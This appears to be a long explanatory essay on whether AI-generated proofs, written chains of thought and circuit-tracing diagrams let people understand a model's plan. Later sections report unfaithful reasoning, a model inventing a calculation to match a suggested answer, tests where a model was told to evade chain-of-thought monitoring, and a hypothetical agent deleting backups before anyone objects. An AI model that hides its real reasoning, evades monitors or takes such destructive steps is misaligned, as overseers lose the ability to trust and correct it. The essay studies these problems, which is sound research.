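| Original Lean library, 20 November | About 17 million lines | Only one file had comments |
| Rubinstein's second draft, 22 November | 265 pages | Proofs of thirteen hypotheses |
| Compact Lean version, 25 November | About 76,000 lines | An accompanying paper |
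| Two long expositions, by 1 December | 1,687 and 1,155 pages | A complete independent human review |

Rubinstein wrote his draft with the help of three AI systems, and it covers only the original zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that he proves from published theorems. He then reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the ordinary language of the subject, none of which the draft proves outright. The proof therefore has many gaps, but the draft is the most useful description of a plan on the list, because a number theorist can see what the argument needs and where.

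Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an article on a Czech technology site, describes a further analysis in which Rubinstein sets out the argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible yet limited in size. These properties conflict because a whole number divisible by 1,000 must be at least 1,000 unless it is zero. Stepanov's polynomial has the same conflict between how often it vanishes and its degree. A reader who knows Stepanov's proof can therefore recognise what the new objects are supposed to do, even without knowing why they exist.

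The same article reports that the company Axiom Math announced on 29 November that it had extended the method to other zeta functions. Its Lean code compiles but takes three outside results as axioms, and someone still has to confirm that these match the published theorems. If the extension holds, a person or an AI system has adapted the plan to a new problem, which is a good sign that the plan has usable parts. If an AI system did the adapting, though, the extension would be little evidence of how well people can navigate the plan.

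### A certificate for a different proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up". Scientific American explained that this means the equations predict an infinite speed at some point, which can't happen in a real fluid. The Lean code came with a paper, which should have helped readers understand the proof. The paper is 166 pages long.

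Verifying the proof in Lean took 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares this with a rule of thumb that a person needs 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, people would have needed 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work for one person. The factor of 20 is a guess, and 17 hours on an unknown number of machines isn't equivalent to 17 hours of labour. Even so, it's hard to imagine anyone paying people to formalise every new paper.

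*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a paper's proof can be wrong even when a computer has certified an AI's formal version of it. In the simplest example, someone wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Her proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the original is 1 and her version is −1. The theorem is still true, because the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the researchers asked ChatGPT to write her argument in Lean, it produced a different proof using the correct factors, and Lean's kernel certified that proof.

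They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. Lemma 8.6 concerns a smooth function F on a torus, which one can picture as a square with opposite edges joined. The lemma requires another function, φ, whose rate of change in the direction (√2 − 1, 1) equals F. The usual method is to break F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k = (k<sub>1</sub>, k<sub>2</sub>), which are how often it oscillates along each side of the square. Dividing each wave by (√2 − 1)k<sub>1</sub> + k<sub>2</sub>, apart from a constant factor, gives the matching wave in φ.

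This number can be very small. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.029, so dividing by it makes the wave about 34 times larger. The paper shows that this enlargement is at most a constant times 1 + |k|, where |k| is the length of k. The enlarged waves must still add up to something finite. The smoothness of F helps with this, because each bounded derivative of F makes its waves shrink by a further factor of about |k|.

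Suppose we want to control the first m derivatives of φ. Taking those derivatives uses up m of these factors, and the division uses up one more. If we have bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F, three factors are left, so the waves shrink like 1/|k|³. The number of waves with |k| close to R is roughly proportional to R, so together they contribute about 1/R², and the sum over all R is finite. With bounds on only m + 3 derivatives, they would contribute about 1/R, and the sum would be infinite.

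The paper's estimate uses m + 4 derivatives in this way. The Lean code uses m + 5 because it applies a more general result, which leaves waves that shrink like 1/|k|⁴ and requires an extra derivative. So the Lean theorem is weaker than the lemma in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative elsewhere in the code, and another place where both an estimate and its argument differ from the paper's.

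The extra derivative doesn't seem to affect the final result, because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order, and the weaker estimate is enough for the Lean proof. The researchers say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The mismatch would matter to a mathematician who learned the lemma from the paper and wanted to use it on a function with bounds on only m + 4 derivatives. She might wrongly assume that Lean had verified the lemma as stated in the paper.

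People would learn a proof's plan from the paper, but the computer has checked only the Lean code. If the two differ, people may come to understand an argument that no computer has checked, and trust it because the computer checked the code.

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites mathematicians who find AI proofs hard to interpret, too concerned with trivial details, or "not written for humans". Outsiders also could not put questions to the model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof, because it was internal to OpenAI. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called this lack of access a major problem for open science.

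### An argument that people could take apart

An earlier result went better. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. If its points are 1/5 apart, each point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance 1. Four of these are five steps away along a row or column, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16, because 65 equals both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49.

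Larger grids allow more, but the gain is slow. For any positive δ, however small, the grid's total falls below n<sup>1+δ</sup> once n is large enough. Paul Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. Understanding AI describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

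The model's argument was written as a paper and relied on a deep theorem from number theory. Mathematicians outside OpenAI simplified and explained the argument. In less than a week, the company Logical Intelligence also used its own AI system to translate the paper into Lean. The translation assumed the theorem and proved that the counterexample follows from it.

This division helps a reader navigate the argument. She can learn what the theorem provides without learning its proof, and study separately how the rest of the argument turns it into points on a plane. If number theorists strengthen the theorem, she knows where the improvement would enter. She also knows that the obvious approach fails because the grid runs out of new neighbours too quickly, so she can see what the new arrangement has to do better.

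The Riemann library offers less help of this kind, partly because it proves more. According to the volunteers' analysis, the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. Much of the rest constructs established mathematics that Lean's library, Mathlib, didn't yet contain. Starting from Mathlib alone gave the theorem a stronger certificate than one that assumes a published result, but it made about a million lines of argument harder to find among fifteen million lines of tools.

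### Building from the ground up

AI systems may tend to write proofs this way. Li and colleagues asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook of geometry and number theory. For each proposition, a model could cite the definitions, the basic assumptions and anything Euclid had already proved, but it didn't see Euclid's proof. The researchers compared its citations with those in Thomas Heath's English edition.

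The similarity between two proofs is the number of sources they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one proof cites propositions 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another cites 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two out of six, so the similarity is 0.33. Proofs from repeated runs of the same Claude model had an average similarity of about 0.68 to one another and about 0.37 to the human text. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. Roughly half of the extra citations were to things that the human proof used indirectly, through a theorem it cited.

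This would make a difference to readers because a named theorem is a subgoal they already recognise. If a proof cites the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, a reader can see what that part is for, but if the proof derives the same fact from earlier results, she has to recognise it for herself.

Much of the difference between the AI proofs and Euclid's may come from how they list their sources. Euclid often relies on a definition without mentioning it, while the models had instructions to record everything they used. The researchers classified about 68% of the Claude proofs as following the same logical path as the human ones at a different level of detail, and only about 27% as taking a different route. The share taking a different route was 7% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and 35% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The comparison also used only one human text, and two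 people who proved the propositions independently might differ from each other just as much. Nobody tested whether readers found the AI proofs harder to learn from.

### From a solution to a definitive theory

Tao gives a broader account of what a proof needs before it is useful to other mathematicians. He starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and repeatedly asks what would go wrong if someone pursued only that. Many of the solutions would be false, so someone has to verify them. A verified proof might be incomprehensible, so someone has to write it up clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest it, accept it and use its ideas in their own work. Finally, the result should become part of the definitive theory of its field, presented with what Tao calls the right proof rather than the first one.

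The Riemann proof has passed the first two stages, and people are working on the third. The unit distance argument has gone further, because outside mathematicians have absorbed its ideas. Tao expects AI to speed up the early stages much more than the later ones, leaving a backlog of proofs in between, which he calls "proof indigestion". In October OpenAI published 706 significant results at once, by Understanding AI's count. If each took one expert a month, together they would take almost 59 years of expert time.

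Better writing would help, but Tao thinks that a proof can be *too* smooth. When a person writes up a difficult argument, the difficulty leaves traces, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. He calls this natural friction and says it shows readers where to slow down. A polished AI text may present hard and routine steps in the same tone. Tao's example is a page by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, which Tao covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

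Tao is an unusually strong reader, and other people may have struggled with the same papers and given up. He distinguishes natural friction from artificial friction, which comes from typing errors and poor organisation. The original Riemann library had plenty of artificial friction, which didn't help readers find the new idea among its 17 million lines. A writer who explains why the obvious approach fails, as in the motivated proofs described earlier, might give readers the same warning as natural friction without making them struggle. An honest history of the false starts might also do this, but Tao notes that current AI tools don't provide one.

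### Is a certified theorem enough?

Some people don't need any of these later stages. For example, a programmer may want to know whether a 100-digit number n is prime. A standard method tests n against a series of smaller numbers, any of which may show that it is composite. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, she only has to try every number up to 2(ln n)², or about 106,000. She has to know that the hypothesis is true and that this limit follows from it, but knowing why the hypothesis is true wouldn't help her.

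Some important theorems may also have no proof that people could understand. Bachman's *The Leiden Declaration* discusses a statement whose authors would accept slower results if this preserved human-centred values in mathematics. Bachman asks what they would do if the alternative to a machine's proof was no proof, and imagines that the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 10 billion lines long. The hypothesis turned out to be an unlucky example, but the general worry is sound, because logicians have proved that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs.

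In an open letter in September, quoted by Li and colleagues, twenty-five Fields medallists called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight. Tao cites a similar view from the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should judge their success by whether their work helps people think more clearly. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, was excited that somebody had settled the Riemann hypothesis but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

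Both sides can be right about their own case, because the programmer needs a fact and Maynard's colleagues need methods for the next problem. They conflict when a field has to decide what to reward. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis and requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December it had not decided whether to give the prize to Alpöge, and its president pointed out that its rules date from before AI.

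Mathematicians had much of this argument fifty years ago over the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through well over a thousand arrangements of regions. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and understand it, and nobody had surveyed the computer's part. He concluded that people's belief in the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment, in which a reliable machine had run and given a certain answer.

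Others replied that people survey a proof only to check it, so better checking would answer the objection. They seem to have been right on this point. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes that a proof assistant formally verified the theorem in 2005. Anyone who still doubts the theorem has to doubt the proof assistant's small kernel instead of a large program. But the verification didn't help people who wanted to survey the proof to learn from it.

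A person can survey the plan of the four-colour proof, despite the size of its computation. If some maps needed five colours, there would be one with the fewest regions. If that map contained a region with only three neighbours, you could remove the region, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the region back and give it a colour its neighbours don't use. So the smallest map that needs five colours can't contain such a region. Appel and Haken found a list of arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. The computer showed that it can't contain any of them.

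A student can learn this in an afternoon without checking any entry on the list. Other mathematicians could use it too. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a new proof with the same plan and a better list of only 633 arrangements. They still needed a computer to check the cases, but they knew what a replacement list had to do before they looked for one. Something comparable would happen with the Riemann proof if a mathematician replaced one of Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses with an easier one, knowing in advance that the rest of the argument would still work.

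## Does a model's written reasoning show its plan?

Tao thought that an honest history of the false starts might help people who read AI proofs. Many language models write something that looks like such a history before they answer. This chain of thought is often hundreds of sentences long and can contain a proposed approach, some calculations, expressions of doubt and a new attempt. Most of the sentences are easy to understand, but a reader who wants the plan also has to work out which of them the answer depended on.

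### Five sentences about a bakery

Suppose a bakery has to close for one day of repairs, and the owner asks a model to choose between Monday and Tuesday. The model has the shop's accounts and some customer comments. It writes the five sentences below and recommends Tuesday. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a researcher can stop the model after any sentence, let it finish from that point 100 times, and count how often it still recommends Tuesday. The numbers here are invented.

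| Sentence | Recommendations of Tuesday, out of 100, after this sentence |
|---|---|
| (Before the first sentence) | 60 |
| 1. The bakery should close on the day that costs it least. | 60 |
| 2. I'll compare the two days by their average sales. | 96 |
| 3. Sales average £900 on Mondays and £800 on Tuesdays. | 96 |
| 4. Many regulars would be upset to miss their Monday loaf, and a small shop lives on goodwill. | 96 |
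| 5. The bakery should close on Tuesday. | 100 |

The persuasive fourth sentence has no effect. The second sentence matters most, though it is dull, because without it the model often compares profits instead. The shop makes £300 on a Monday and £450 on a Tuesday after wages and ingredients, so it would do better to close on Monday.

An owner who thinks the regulars decided the matter will make bad predictions. If the regulars tell her they don't mind missing a Monday, she may expect the recommendation to change, but it won't. She could change it by asking about profits.

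The third sentence also has no measured effect, although the argument depends on it. Once the model had written that it would compare sales, it was going to look them up with or without that sentence. A sentence with no measured effect may therefore play no part in the reasoning, or it may be a necessary step that the model would have taken anyway.

### Readers and the missing sentence

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) reports an experiment on whether people can tell when one sentence in a model's reasoning depends on an earlier one. The researchers used 30 chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 grade-school maths problems. To test for a dependency, they deleted one sentence that came before a target sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the target again. They switched off the randomness,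 so any change had to come from the deletion. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning, from 0 to 10. The researchers took a rating of 2 or less to mean that the target depended on the deleted sentence and 8 or more to mean that it didn't, and they left out everything in between.

Eighty English-speaking graduates then answered 50 questions. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning up to the target, and four marked sentences, exactly one of which would have changed the target if deleted. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would have begun without that sentence.

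Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. With 80 participants, the average is accurate to about two percentage points, so as a group they did slightly better than chance on these questions. A scientific background didn't help, and neither did experience with AI or spending longer on a question.

Agreement among readers was a weak guide to the right answer. On 25 of the questions, at least half the readers chose the same sentence, and that sentence was right on ten of them (40%). (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions.) Someone guessing at random would get ten or more of the 25 right about 7% of the time.

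Scores also differed widely between the models. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 21% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that whatever participants looked for in its text tended to lead them to the wrong sentence.

In one question, for example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model begins the next one with "So first, maybe I should find". A sensible reader would instead choose the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but deleting it changes nothing because the problem itself is still in the model's prompt.

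This example also makes the result look less alarming. Both versions presumably end with 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres, since the models solved every problem in the study. The test was about what caused the next sentence, so a reader can fail it and still understand the solution well enough to work out the distance if James added a fourth sprint.

Levy and colleagues call the ability they tested a necessary condition for the text to explain the model's process. That seems right if the reader wants to predict the model, as the bakery owner did. It isn't necessary for someone who only wants to use the argument on the page. A mathematician, for example, can use a plan that makes sense of a proof whether or not the proof's author had that plan.

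### Sentences that steer the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured effects on the final answer instead. They chose ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

Their main method is the one in the bakery table. They let the model finish 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, then compared the two sets of answers. If p′(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a without the sentence and p(a) is the share with it, the effect is the sum over all answers of

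p′(a) × ln(p′(a) / p(a))

For the bakery's second sentence, this is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.96) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.04), or about 0.64. For the fourth sentence it is 0.

This understates the effect of a sentence that the model would probably have written anyway. Many of the continuations that start after the bakery's first sentence will begin with some version of "I'll compare sales", so they still contain the idea in the second sentence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the continuations in which the replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original.

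By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt about earlier work had larger effects than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, ranks calculations highest. But interrupting the model right after it states a plan gives it no chance to carry the plan out, so the plan can't improve the answer.

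In one of the ten problems, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first works toward 5 × 4 = 20. In sentence 13 it switches to converting the number to decimal, and its chance of finishing with the right answer rises sharply. The number is 419,430, which lies between 2<sup>18</sup> and 2<sup>19</sup> and so has 19 binary digits. The model then compares this with its earlier 20, rechecks its arithmetic, and in sentence 66 finds that it had wrongly counted the leading zero in 0110, the binary form of the first 6.

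The researchers also traced such links with a second method, which leaves a sentence in the text but stops the model from using it when writing later ones. This linked the early decision to recheck the 20 with the later discovery that the two answers disagreed, and with the explanation in sentence 66. The two methods' results for which sentences affect which were only loosely correlated (0.2 on average), and the researchers describe the work as preliminary.

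This chain of thought contains a plan, with recognisable subgoals and a rejected alternative, and a careful reader might well find it. But the researchers confirmed that sentence 13 was the turning point by rerunning the model. Testing every sentence in a typical chain this way, with 100 continuations for each, takes more than 14,000 continuations.

### Mistakes are easier to find

*GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study in which people did much better. Participants read solutions to five problems and chose the step they thought most critical in each from four options. One option was the step with the largest measured effect on reaching the right answer, and the other three were random steps. On average, 66% of participants chose the step with the largest effect, with a range of 44% to 88% across the problems.

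The two studies asked about different things, which may explain much of the gap. Yu and colleagues also describe the critical steps as turning points in reasoning *failures*. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to give the date 24 hours from now, given that a week ago it was 1 September, and it goes wrong early by misreading the question. A reader who knows the answer should be 9 September can look for the error.

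Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found the same asymmetry when language models did the reading. They measured how likely a model was to reach its eventual answer after each step, and labelled the steps that clearly changed this likelihood, about 2% of the total. Then they trained other models to pick out those steps from the text. They tested these models on new solutions from the datasets used in training. Of the steps ranked in the top 0.5%, between 55% and 60% were among those labelled when the solution was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right. The researchers suggest that part of the difference arises because wrong answers often appear suddenly in the last step, where they are easy to flag.

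Two sentences in a correct solution can look equally important but have very different effects. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and that sentence had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. It found a wrong sign there, and its chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%.

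Du and colleagues' results don't entirely support the idea that planning has a special role. In correct solutions by a small reasoning model, the steps that most often mattered were expressions of doubt and calculations. Du and colleagues used a different model and measure, so it is too early to conclude that planning sentences generally steer a chain of thought.

### Misread text and misleading text

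The model's chain of thought states the real reason for its recommendation in the second sentence, but it misleads the bakery's owner because she misreads how the sentences fit together. A better reader could avoid that mistake. Suppose instead that her request had mentioned that the builder, her brother-in-law, would prefer Tuesday, and that this had decided the recommendation, but the model had written the same five sentences. Even a better reader couldn't find the real reason in the text, because the model left it out. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer, so this one would be unfaithful.

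Better presentation may also reduce misreading. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found chains of thought long and repetitive, and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model went back to correct its reasoning. In *ReTrace* (2025), Felder, Miller and colleagues had another language model divide each chain into phases with short summaries, which readers could open to see the original text. Eighteen people described the model's strategy, and two researchers scored the descriptions from 0 to 2 without knowing which display each person had used. The median score was 1 for plain text and 1.5 for the structured displays.

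The headings also showed how little of the text was needed. On a problem that amounts to 48 + 24 = 72, the model spent 65% of its steps checking and refining its work. One participant noticed that in all three problems the model had found the solution by the end of the second phase. But Felder and colleagues don't claim that the text matches the model's underlying process, so a reader could summarize the text perfectly and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

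*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a test closer to navigating. It gives a weaker language model the first part of a chain of thought and measures how well that model can finish the work. Researchers could give people the same task and change one of the facts before they start.

The evidence on faithfulness is discouraging. Du and colleagues summarise experiments, including one by Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025, in which models often followed a hint in the question without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) reports that models' performance depended more on whether they could see a final answer than on the reasoning steps they saw. The paper suggests that models' reasoning may often justify an answer after the fact, though it mainly used one dataset.

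Du and colleagues ran their own version with 100 personal disputes in which most people thought the storyteller was in the wrong. When they added a cue suggesting the opposite, a small model's agreement with the cue rose from 37% to 95%. The share of its chains of thought with at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer fell from 58% to 15%. In most cases, the cue had determined the answer before the model wrote out its reasoning.

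*State over Tokens* (2025), which Levy co-wrote, argues that people should stop treating a model's written reasoning as an explanation. A language model produces text a small piece at a time and carries its work forward through what it has already written. On this view, the words are more like intermediate values in a computer's memory, and their meaning in English may differ from what they do for the model. This would explain how "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" could matter more than a sentence full of numbers. The English meaning can still be useful, though, and in the base-16 problem it fitted the measured effects well.

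### Is the text becoming less informative?

AI companies also check chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, usually with other AI systems. Monitorability is how reliably such signs can be found. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September, reports that monitorability was lower than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, the model's system card calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

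OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in the company's alignment tests. Even so, OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought; evidence from inside the model is one candidate.

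Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so let a model do more work before it writes anything down. Some outside experts worry more about the models that come after Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

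### What imperfect text is good for

The case for monitoring doesn't require chains of thought to be complete or perfectly faithful. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called the method valuable but "fragile", and the company has said that monitoring helped reduce misaligned behaviour in its models. Du and colleagues, summarising the research, report that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. This is a reason to expect the text to be informative when it matters most, on difficult tasks that a model can't do without writing out at least some of its working.

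A monitor can also miss a lot and still be useful. Suppose it detects only 30% of the runs in which the model has a bad intention. If its failures were independent, it would have about a 97% chance of detecting at least one of ten such runs. But they may not be independent, because a model that leaves something out of one chain of thought may leave it out of all of them.

This is a good argument for keeping chains of thought readable, but detecting a bad intention takes much less than understanding a plan. The manager whose AI agent is cutting her company's storage costs might read in its reasoning that it will delete the old backups before anyone objects. She could then stop it at once, without knowing what the other 39 actions are for. If she reads only sensible remarks about prices, she still doesn't know whether the company could recover from a failure halfway through.

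A reader can learn more from a model's written reasoning by treating it as a guess about the plan and testing it. The bakery owner could do this in a minute by telling the model that her regulars don't mind missing a Monday, and asking again. If the answer stayed the same, she would know to look at the other sentences in the reasoning. The manager would have to rerun her agent on a copy of the company's systems, because the agent may already have moved the backups by the time she doubts its reasoning.

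## Do explanations of a model's internal circuits show its plan?

The bakery owner could only change her question and watch how the recommendation changed. A researcher with access to the model's internals can also look at the numbers it computes to produce each word, change some of them, and see what happens to the answer. If those numbers contain a plan, she may find it even when the written reasoning leaves it out.

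A language model handles text as tokens, each usually a word or part of one. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Attention layers move information between these lists. The layers between them process each list separately, using simple units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *features* instead. A feature is a pattern in the numbers that tends to appear with something a person can recognise, such as the state of Texas or words that rhyme with "it". A *circuit* is a group of features and the links through which they strengthen or weaken one another and make a particular output more or less likely.

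### Tracing one word

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a way to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the circuit behind a single token. In one example, a small 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG".

The researchers first train a replacement for the model's neurons, with up to ten million features, to reproduce the original layers' outputs while using only a few features at a time. On a test that leaves out the easiest tokens, the largest replacement on its own predicts the same next token as the original model about half the time. To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the two differ and hold the attention layers at the settings the original model used. The output then matches the original model's exactly, though the replacement may still compute it differently.

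Next they list the features that are active on this prompt, around a hundred for each token, and work out how much each one contributes to later ones. A link's weight is the strength of the sending feature multiplied by its connection to the receiving one. To use invented numbers, suppose a "Digital" feature has strength 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for writing "DA", and an "Analytics" feature has strength 3 and a connection of 1 to the same feature. The links have weights of 2 and 3, so the "DA" feature receives 5 in total.

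Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph to the parts that most influence the output. They also score how much of the input to the important parts comes from features rather than unexplained corrections. For another acronym, a graph with 236 items scored 0.87, and one with 27 items scored 0.58. A person then groups related features, such as three that respond to "digital" in different settings.

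All of this describes the replacement model, so the last step is to change the features in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics", the features for writing "DA" weakened, as the graph predicted.

In one addition problem, predictions from the graph were right about which part of the answer would go wrong when features were suppressed, but not always about what would replace it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59, one path through the graph estimates that the sum is near 92, and another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. When the features for "ends in 6" are suppressed, the model answers 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answers 91.

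### A rhyme chosen in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes using this method to find a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" were active there, and they activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to write most of the line before choosing a word that rhymed and made sense.

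The choice of ending also affected the words before it. In a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made "like a" more likely. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the ending changed only if they did this at the line break.

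They then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. A poem about the silver moon originally ended with the line "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends with "hare", which suggests that the feature represents some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

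This is a plan in the sense used here, though a very small one. It has a subgoal, reaching "rabbit", and a visible alternative. Someone who knows about the "rabbit" features can also navigate a little, because they can predict how the line will change without those features. But the plan covers only seven words, and each graph explains only one token. To follow a chain of thought with hundreds of sentences, a researcher would need thousands of graphs and some way to connect them.

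Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the replacement model may have no feature for the planned word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a simple program could read information about the coming rhyme from the numbers at the line break, more easily in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced those numbers, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them to produce the rhyme. In the others, a researcher who only read the numbers might have mistaken this information for a plan the model was using.

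Circuits can also reveal a plan that the written reasoning conceals. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which does give 4 when multiplied by 5. The graph showed that the model had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5, with no sign that it had calculated a cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written calculation changed to fit.

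### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One large gap in the graphs comes from holding the attention layers fixed. Suppose the model is asked what year the Second World War ended and correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph shows that a feature marking option B led to the answer "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases, in which they considered the graphs essentially useless.

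The corrections are another gap, because each one stands for something the replacement failed to reproduce. When a request for malicious software was disguised with scrambled spelling, almost everything in the graph above the scrambled words was a correction. The researchers could see that features for refusing were active but couldn't trace what had activated them.

Graphs also show only active features, but sometimes the important fact is that a feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are on by default but can be switched off by a familiar name. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone when it recognizes only the name, researchers have to explain why those features stayed off. This limitation matters even more for plans, because an alternative that the model ruled out early may leave no active feature behind. "Habit"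 was still active at the line break, so researchers could see it was a candidate. If the model had suppressed a third candidate before then, the graph might not have included it.

Some explanations may also be simpler than the process they describe. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a replacement model trained one layer at a time showed a chain of seven features for Copenhagen. Ameisen and colleagues' version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model has a stage in which the features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other, the graph hides it. When the researchers changed a feature, the replacement model predicted the effects on the next layer reasonably well, but its errors grew over the layers after that.

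### From one prompt to a general mechanism

An attribution graph is a local explanation, because its active features, attention settings and corrections are all specific to one prompt. A slightly different prompt may produce a different graph. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A researcher who found a "say during" feature on one prompt might therefore miss much of the mechanism on another.

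The researchers can also study the connections between features without choosing a prompt, but many strong connections join features that are never active together, so these connections have no effect in practice. Addition was easier to study because the researchers could test each feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. These tests exposed mistakes in their labels. They had concluded from examples of ordinary text that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They wonder how many such mistakes they would make with features for refusing requests, which nobody can test on every possible input.

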